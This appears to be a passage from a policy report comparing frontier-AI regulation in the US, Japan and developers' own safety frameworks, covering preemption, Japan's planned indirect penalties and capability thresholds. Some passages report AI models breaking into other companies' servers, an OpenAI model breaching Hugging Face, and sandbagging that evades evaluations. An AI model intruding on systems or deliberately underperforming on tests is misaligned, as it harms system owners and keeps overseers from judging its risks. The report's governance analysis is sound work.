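The government would need some of that time to hire. ARI argues that no healthy market for independent verification exists yet, so government examiners should do all the work at first. Private firms could join once the regulator had certified enough of them as competent, and the government would later assign one of each developer's two verifiers. Assigning a verifier addresses a weakness in the Illinois audit, where the developer chooses and pays its auditor. ARI also wants separate checks on whether a developer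 follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, while the state laws mostly deal with the first question.

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto them.

### The dispute over preemption

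Since 2025, the Trump administration has wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year but dropped it. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. According to CSIS, the order Trump signed in December 2025 instead created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

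In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would preempt burdensome state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily preempted some state laws.

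Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that the federal government should set the rules. A developer sells the same model in every state and cannot easily train a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state can set policy for the whole country. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticizes an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The three state laws already differ on incident-reporting deadlines and registration, and other legislatures could add more differences. Federal agencies also have classified information about cyberattacks and weapons that a state regulator would struggle to obtain.

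The best argument against preemption is that no federal law yet exists to replace the state laws. If Congress had overridden them in 2026 without replacing them, frontier developers would have been freed from their only binding American duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, leaving only voluntary pledges. CSIS adds that states have been useful test beds. The strictest bills failed and the more modest ones became law, and Congress can learn from both.

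The burden of complying with differing state laws seems modest for frontier developers so far, because the three laws are so similar. The argument for uniform rules is stronger for laws on particular uses of AI, such as Colorado's, because they affect many more companies, including small ones without a legal department. It would also become stronger for frontier developers if states began to require conflicting safeguards.

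Much of the dispute is now about what kind of preemption Congress should choose. A federal ceiling would prevent states from requiring more than federal law does, while a federal floor would allow it. If Congress passed a law without an audit requirement, a ceiling covering the subject would end Illinois's audit requirement, but a floor would leave it in place.

None of the three current bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The first FRONTIER Act was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

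ARI's version of a floor would remove some of the duplication. A developer that complied with the federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. For instance, it could file one incident report instead of three if the federal rule was at least as strict as the states'. It would still have to meet any stricter state rule separately, so the industry would not get the single national rulebook it wants.

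## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the amendment drafted in 2026

Japan's AI Promotion Act dates from 2025. It does not sort developers into tiers and carries no penalties. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment that would require companies offering highly capable AI in Japan to take safety measures and report grave harm. Three of the seven members of the working group behind the amendment had written a 2024 proposal on regulating frontier models, which the government did not take up at the time.

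### The proposals of 2024

Four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wrote that proposal, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), in February 2024. They observed that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for frontier models. In Japan, existing statutes and industry rules already governed much of what people did with AI, and the G7's Hiroshima Process had produced voluntary guidelines for developers and providers. This left open whether frontier models needed their own law.

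The party itself was more cautious. Its white paper that April, 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), aimed to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It proposed relying first on voluntary action by companies, backed by guidelines and only the minimum necessary binding law.

*「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (AI戦略チーム, May 2024), a Cabinet Office paper, discussed developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately from companies that provide or use such AI. Officials were therefore already considering tiers based on both risk level and a company's place in the supply chain.

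### Why the 2025 Act has no penalties

The government then gave the question to an expert group, which met seven times from July 2024 and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others. According to the official summary of its report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要*, many people in Japan were anxious about AI, and the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. The experts wanted to reduce this anxiety without slowing development. They recommended combining existing laws with guidelines, and having the state investigate problems and advise companies. They also wanted the government to keep reviewing whether this was enough.

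This was a defensible choice for a country with no developer to rival OpenAI or Google. Strict duties might have discouraged domestic companies trying to catch up, while the models with the most dangerous abilities came from abroad. But it relied on companies cooperating when the government asked.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The Act created a strategy headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, and requires an AI Basic Plan. Most of what it expects of companies is in Articles 7 and 16, which are described in a 2026 news report by 日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 16, the state gathers information on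 AI development and use, and analyses cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights. It can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures".

If a company declines to answer questions under Article 16, officials can ask again or offer advice, but they cannot fine the company. The power to analyse cases applies only after an infringement has happened, so it is poorly suited to a model that could help someone attack a power grid but has not yet done so.

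In December 2025 the government added guidelines that call for a risk-based approach. They treat this as a principle of good management, by which each organisation assesses the risks of its own AI work and takes precautions in proportion. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the guidelines do not assign developers to legal classes, and they set no penalty for a company that misjudges its own risks.

A separate set of guidelines for businesses, also non-binding, is due for an update in March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that officials want the update to cover AI agents and robots. It would set out separate measures for developers, providers and users, such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when it behaves abnormally.

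### What changed in 2026

The government was already revising its Basic Plan by June 2026. It allowed less than a week for comments on the draft, as the business association 新経済連盟 complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026). The association asked for about a month and noted that the consultation on the guidelines had been run in much the same way. Also in June, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council gave their own advice in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026). They favoured rules that specify results over detailed technical requirements, but added that modernising regulation could mean new or stricter rules where the risk justified them.

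The review of the Act itself began in the autumn. On 22 October, a council chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara listed it among five topics for reform, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026). Six days later, a Cabinet Office working group held its first meeting, chaired by George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its members include Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada and Naoto Ikegai, who wrote the February 2024 proposal with two others. The remaining members are an AI researcher, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

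The working group's main evidence against the existing law was that the state had failed to get information under it. In its outline of 18 November, the group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with a state inquiry under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) notes that the outline did not name the companies or the inquiry. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a frontier developer withheld something important or a smaller company ignored a questionnaire, but either case would show that the government cannot compel an answer.

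Members had made similar points at the first meeting. One thought the time might have come to require some disclosures by law. Another asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely. A third noted that Japan's industry laws mostly apply near the point of use, so nothing covers the development and testing of a model. Some members urged restraint. They warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law applied to them, and that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad.

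On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security hosted by France that Japan would review the Act and related rules. Two days later, the working group saw a first draft of the new duties.

### One cell in a grid of four

The draft of 11 November starts by separating AI above a certain level of performance from all other AI, and "specified risks" from all other risks. This produces four combinations, and officials saw a strong need for new law in only one of them:

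| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain level of performance | New binding duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

The specified risks are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The new law would be relevant if a highly capable chatbot helped someone write an attack on a hospital's network, but Japan would rely on its existing rules if the same chatbot gave a recruiter biased advice about job applicants. The list is much shorter than the EU's list of systemic risks. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the outline sets no threshold for casualties or damage.

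Officials also distinguished companies that provide AI as a service from the people and companies that use it. They argued that criminal law and industry rules can deal with many harmful uses, but that nothing comparable exists for providers. The duties would therefore apply to providers, whereas the American state laws apply to whoever trained the model. This difference matters little for OpenAI, which trains its models and sells access to them, but it matters for a developer that publishes its weights and leaves others to run the service.

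### The five items in the November outline

The 18 November outline expanded the four items of the first draft to five.

| Item | What the law would provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Providers must take measures to keep people safe from AI risks | Which measures are enough |
| Reports | Providers report grave harm, and the state can demand information | Deadlines and what counts as grave |
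| Recommendations and orders | The state can recommend safety measures, then order them | How quickly it can move from one to the other |
| Penalties | For breaching the reporting duty or an order | Type and maximum |
| AI Safety Institute | A larger role for the body that evaluates models | Which new tasks it gets |

The safety duty has since become somewhat clearer. On 29 November, IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) relayed examples from a report by the news agency Kyodo. Companies would have to make their models refuse questions whose answers could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent their AI from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during tests in 2026.

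Refusals alone are a fairly weak safeguard, because users keep finding ways around them. It is also difficult to define which cybersecurity questions a model should refuse, since a hospital's own engineers may ask the same ones as an attacker. But Japan's approach is easier for a small agency to check than the EU's developer-defined criteria, because officials can ask a model the forbidden questions.

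The reporting item combines two duties. A provider would have to report grave harm on its own initiative and answer the state's requests for information. The second duty could apply before any harm has occurred, because the working group considered it essential that the government be able to gather information quickly when grave harm has happened or may happen. That would fill the gap in Article 16.

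Japan's AI Safety Institute already evaluates the safety of AI models. The working group discussed the institute's role at its 11 November meeting, but expanding the institute was not among that meeting's four items. A scheme based on what AI models can do needs someone to test them, and if the government did so, companies would have less incentive to avoid discovering dangerous abilities. But the outline does not commit the government to giving the institute more staff or access to models before release.

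The outline also does not require developers to publish a safety framework, undergo an outside audit or get approval before release. Japan would rely more than California does on private exchanges between companies and officials, so outsiders may learn less about how a developer manages risk.

### How the indirect penalty works

The working group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and that Japan did not need to change its policy of promoting both. It rejected direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing or using AI. It proposed "indirect" ones, which punish a refusal to report or obey. In the sequence that Kyodo describes, a company would go through these steps:

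1. The company fails to take adequate safety measures. This breaches its duty but carries no penalty.
2. The government learns of the problem, from the company's own report or by demanding information. Refusing the demand can bring a penalty.
3. The government recommends specific improvements.
4. If the company ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to make them.
5. If the company disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

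Suppose a provider sells an AI agent with hardly any restrictions, and the agent shuts down a hospital's computers. The provider reports the incident at once, answers every question and adds the restrictions the government recommends. It would pay no penalty under the AI law, though the hospital might still sue. A provider that had taken good precautions could face a penalty if its agent caused the same damage and it refused to explain what had happened.

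There is a good argument for this approach, although it looks perverse if penalties are meant to punish carelessness. Nobody can yet state precisely which measures make a frontier model safe enough, so a company could not know in advance whether its conduct would breach a general duty of safety. An order specifies exactly what the company must do. The scheme also punishes withholding information, the behaviour that most hinders a government trying to understand a new risk. That fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's emphasis on reducing uncertainty better than a large fine for a vague offence would.

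The law's weakness is that it would do little to deter the first accident, which may matter most when biological weapons are involved. At the October meeting, the working group also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties for cases that threaten public safety, but the outline adopted neither. An emergency order would be easier to add because it could keep the indirect principle and let the government skip the recommendation when people are in immediate danger.

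Two details of the sequence are still unclear. The outline's list of items attaches penalties to breaches of orders, as Kyodo's account does, but its explanation refers to companies that do not follow a recommendation. If ignoring a recommendation were enough for a penalty, step 4 would be unnecessary. The explanation also mentions only reports that officials have requested, so it is unclear whether a company could be punished for not reporting an incident that officials had not asked about. The second question matters more because an authority can only request a report on something it has heard of.

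### How large the penalties might be

The 18 November outline set no maximum fine. An expert panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November, but neither Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) nor IT之家's account of the Kyodo report gives an amount. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a company that disobeys an order, with up to a year in prison for individuals. No news agency or government source has confirmed these figures, so this report treats them as provisional. The article also mentions on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name uncooperative companies publicly.

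If the figure is right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it would be about 0.003% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. The order itself and the publicity around it would probably matter more to such a company than the fine, since few providers would want Japanese customers to learn that they had defied a safety order.

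Prison terms could worry a provider's managers in Tokyo but would be hard to impose on executives in San Francisco or Hangzhou. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which relays an earlier Kyodo report, says that covering American developers raises the question of how to protect their Japanese users. An order to suspend a service would stop the danger but also cut off businesses that depend on the service.

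### Which companies the amendment would cover

The working group proposed limiting the duties to providers that meet two tests. First, their AI must be capable of playing a central part in causing grave harm. Services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those that do only one specialised task, might be exempt. Second, people in Japan must use the service to a certain extent.

Neither test has a numerical threshold yet. Officials showed the working group the European and American compute thresholds. At the October meeting, a member objected that the compute needed would fall over time and said Japan should also measure capabilities. The outline follows this advice in principle, but it doesn't specify which evaluations would count or what result would put a provider in the tier.

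An ability test could cover dangerous models that other regimes miss, such as a small biology model that helps to design pathogens, because such a model might well play a central part in grave harm. If the drafters limit the exemption for specialised services to those whose specialised design makes them safe, the test will still cover the biology model, but if they exempt all specialised services, Japan will have the same gap as the EU.

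The use test is harder to justify as a measure of danger, because someone abroad could use a model with no Japanese customers to attack a Japanese port. The working group had legal and practical reasons for the test, namely that a national law should concern harm in Japan and that a company should be able to recognise that it has duties there. A company with many Japanese users can reasonably be expected to know that Japanese law applies to it.

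The wording may determine whether the tier covers Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted. Anthropic's Claude is apparently one of the services the government has in mind, according to Jiji Press. The outline refers to how widely people in Japan use a service, which might leave out a restricted model. IT之家 instead describes companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and provide highly capable AI. Under that version, Claude's users could bring Mythos into the tier as well. Counting users by company would be better, because developers often restrict a model when they consider it dangerous.

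Foreign providers that pass both tests would also be covered. Faisal reports that the government would designate the companies, so they would not have to classify themselves, but this account is again the only source for the claim.

Models that a developer keeps for internal use would be a difficult case. The internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was not a service that anyone in Japan could buy. The duty to prevent break-ins might still apply to OpenAI because it provides other services, or it might cover only those services themselves. On 11 November, officials left open how to regulate each stage from research to sale.

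### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many Japanese companies use models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in their products. The working group thought the original provider should normally take the safety measures, since it can change the model. It advised caution about placing the same duties on companies that only add AI to their products when the law already ensures that AI's safety. This sensible approach avoids the burden on ordinary businesses that critics saw in the Texas bill HB 1709.

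But this reasoning does not apply to every downstream company. If a business's fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the original provider's safeguards no longer protect anyone. The EU's compute test for modified models would rarely apply to such a change. Japan could do better by asking whether the change weakens the safeguards, but the outline proposes no test.

Open-weight models pose an even harder problem. Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a highly capable model and a hosting company in Osaka sells access to it. The laboratory may provide no service in Japan, so the hosting company would be the obvious provider. It might not know how the laboratory trained the model, but it could at least filter requests and monitor customers. If people download the weights and run the model themselves, there may be no provider. In October, members raised the problem of open models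 whose developers are unknown, and the outline does not solve it.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three US companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office has withheld the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 summarises those of Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group.

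| Company | Request | Position in the 18 November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers only | Broadly accepted, but for providers |
| Anthropic | Binding incident reports, and a risk report every six months | Incident reports only |
| Anthropic | One evaluation and one report that several countries accept | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
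| Google | No duties that apply before release | No approval step, but the timing of the safety duty is open |
| Google | Incident reports only for cases such as actual serious damage in Japan | Reports of grave harm, with wider powers to demand information |
| Google | Safety standards for all companies, whatever their size, origin or openness | Foreign companies included, weaker models left out |
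| SB Intuitions | Limits on what companies must disclose, and care with trade secrets | Accepted in principle |
| SB Intuitions | Rules that work equally for services from abroad | Accepted in principle |

Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were "insufficient". It also suggested that reports under the Hiroshima Process should count towards any legal reporting duty. Google warned against a rigid approach and wanted incident reports to fit Japan's existing system for cybersecurity incidents so that companies would not have to report twice.

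The two American companies disagree most about what the government should learn before an accident. Officials would learn about a dangerous ability from a six-monthly risk report while there was still time to respond, whereas Google's narrower reports would arrive only after serious damage. The outline would let officials demand information, which is a compromise of sorts, but they would need to know when to ask. A regular report would be more reliable, and it should add little work for a company that already sends California quarterly summaries of its internal risk assessments.

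The outline matches many of the companies' requests, but this is weak evidence that they shaped it, because members of the working group had already raised predictability and enforcement abroad two weeks before the hearing. SB Intuitions' request will be much harder to carry out than to accept. If a foreign provider ignores an order, a Japanese competitor that obeys the same law will have paid for safeguards that the foreign provider lacks.

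### The timetable for the bill

Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year. According to Jiji Press, the government wants to complete the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Faisal expects it to submit the bill in the 2027 ordinary session. Ordinary sessions usually open in January.

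## Capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

Japan's working group wants its tier to depend on what AI can do, but it has not chosen any tests. The leading developers already test what their own models can do. Each has a safety framework that sets capability thresholds, which are descriptions of certain dangerous abilities, and promises stronger safeguards for a model of any size that reaches one.

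Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company could define "intolerable" for itself.

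*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with safety frameworks, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Three developers' thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers and is meant to satisfy California and EU law. Tiers 2 and 3 appear to correspond to High and Critical, because both documents describe the top cyberattack level in almost the same words. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

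| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, tests for ways around the filters, security for model weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | At least the same protections, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
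| OpenAI, tier 2 | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory tools to make a regulated or new one without human help | Safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI plans no release |
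| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards | A set approach to safeguards and a recommended security level |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both have a lower threshold for help to novices and a higher one for new weapons, but they could classify the same model differently. A model that could run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen on its own would be in OpenAI's top tier. Under Anthropic's framework, it would probably cross only the lower threshold, because the pathogen is not new.

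OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is set against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies used today's tools as the baseline instead, each could argue that its model added little because competitors' models already gave the same help.

None of the three companies relies on a single test score. OpenAI runs automated tests before release and sets in advance the results that suggest a model may have reached a tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and reaches a "holistic judgment". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Every three to six months, it explains its reasoning in a risk report approved by its chief executive and the officer responsible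 for the policy. Google DeepMind (2025) combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. An outsider who repeated the tests therefore could not be sure of reaching the same classification.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

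For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard their model weights at roughly the fourth of five security levels on the think tank RAND's scale. In its own plan, it promises only protections at least as strong as those for known weapons.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, but both involve models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither promise, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it makes the framework a weaker substitute for law, because a statute could bind all the competitors at once.

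OpenAI cut its capability levels to two in April 2025 and moved persuasion out of the framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A year later, OpenAI brought the risk back as harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, probably because the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no levels for it.

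The highest level was first used in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

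The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed, and that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. But OpenAI itself had written the threshold, decided whether Astra met it and chosen the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels it had imagined mostly in 2023.

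Google DeepMind made smaller changes. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones in some risk areas.

### How to build a risk tier

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk tier describes how much harm to expect. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well the safeguards work. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a method borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation:

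1. Describe a scenario that leads step by step from the model's abilities to the harm.
2. Estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
3. Decide how much risk is acceptable and draw the boundaries between tiers.
4. Assign safeguards to each tier.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten groups a year try to make a certain pathogen, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the expected toll rises to 500, an increase of 400. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from getting the model's help, the increase is only 40.

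A government that accepted no more than 50 additional expected deaths would allow the model with those safeguards but not without them. If the number of groups doubled and the safeguards still stopped nine in ten, the model would add 80 expected deaths and move into a higher tier, even though the model itself had not changed. It would be above the same capability threshold in all these cases.

The figures needed to set numerical tiers are hard to find. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are the best candidate for such tiers, because companies already report many of them and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where numbers are too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios, and capability thresholds only as a last resort. Biological attacks are so rare that any estimate of their frequency would be very rough, so a capability threshold seems a reasonable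 substitute for now. Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety margin to any tier, with a larger margin where measurements are less reliable.

By this definition, OpenAI's "risk tiers" are capability thresholds, because they describe abilities and include no probability or number of deaths. The EU's Code of Practice accepts such tiers. Caputo and colleagues also argue that governments and the public should take the third step. A company can estimate how many deaths its model might cause, but it has no special standing to decide how many are acceptable.

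### What the tests can miss

A test becomes saturated when models answer nearly all of it correctly. Easy tests can still clear a weak model, since one that fails textbook questions is unlikely to guide a novice through laboratory work. But passing does not show whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI accepts that passing some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but published a sabotage risk report anyway.

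Researchers can test more directly whether a model helps novices by giving them a task with and without it. These studies are slow, and their results are hard to compare because the studies differ in whom they count as a novice and which tools the comparison group may use.

Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can recognise the right answer has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting it at least once in 20 independent attempts. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

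Underestimating a model's capabilities can leave it without safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control take this into account. A tier 1 model may underperform when instructed to, while a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A tier 2 model could therefore look like a tier 1 model in the tests meant to tell them apart. Sandbagging in a biology test could keep a developer from adding safeguards.

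Even a correct classification does not ensure that the safeguards work. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons, but these filters did not run on traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so reviewers later had to search the raw transcripts. The Claude model they used flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests.

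That is reassuring about the actual harm but much less so about the system, because Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

Filters also block legitimate science, so developers have a good reason to loosen them. Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Blocking legitimate work and allowing dangerous work both do harm, and at present the company alone decides how to balance the two.

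### The developers' replies

Developers say they need to revise their frameworks because the science is immature. Anthropic found that detailed lists of required controls were too rigid for future models, and that testing every three months made its teams rush. Some revisions correct real mistakes, but others reduce what the company has promised. For example, in May 2025, the month it first released models with its stronger protections, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger.

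Developers can also point to their caution when results are unclear. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, as it did with Astra. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that its biology filters had failed, which a company interested only in its reputation might have avoided.

Developers also use outside reviewers. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures. It must have outsiders review the substance of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. A report on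 a model that had crossed only a biological threshold would not automatically require this review.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each model, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. It suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California's SB 53 takes much the same approach but sets a higher revenue threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

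### What a regulator would need

Before writing these thresholds into law, a regulator would need common definitions of a novice, a catastrophic weapon and the tools used for comparison. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording on known biological weapons is similar enough to be a starting point. A compute threshold could still be a first filter for which developers must run the tests, if the regulator could add other developers.

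It would also need a rule for doubtful results. A good one, drawn from OpenAI's handling of Astra, would treat a model as dangerous until the developer can rule the danger out. Developers would then gain nothing by skipping a test. Some harmless models would need expensive safeguards, so a developer should be able to present new evidence and have its model reclassified.

Someone other than the developer would have to check the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A regulator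 that adopted capability thresholds now would therefore still have to trust developers to some extent. The failure of Anthropic's filters suggests that auditors should also check whether safeguards are running on every route into a model, including those for contractors.

Legislators would also have to decide which of a developer's promises the law should enforce. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53, and OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its California framework. A developer that broke a stricter promise in its voluntary policy could argue that California's penalties for breaking a framework did not apply.

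The regulator would then have to decide how much freedom to give developers in choosing safeguards. Caputo and colleagues say the regulator could either set a limit on risk and let each company find the cheapest way to stay below it, or require particular safeguards whatever they cost. The first option requires reliable estimates of how much each safeguard reduces risk, which nobody has for biological weapons. Requiring strong protection for model weights would be a sensible place to start, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model.

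## How three governments responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

An authority can check a developer's claims about a dangerous model only if it can use the model. For much of 2026, few governments could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was better than most human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The United States, Japan and the European Union all treated it as a serious security matter, but they had no shared risk tier for it and no agreed rule on who should have access.

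### The restricted release in April

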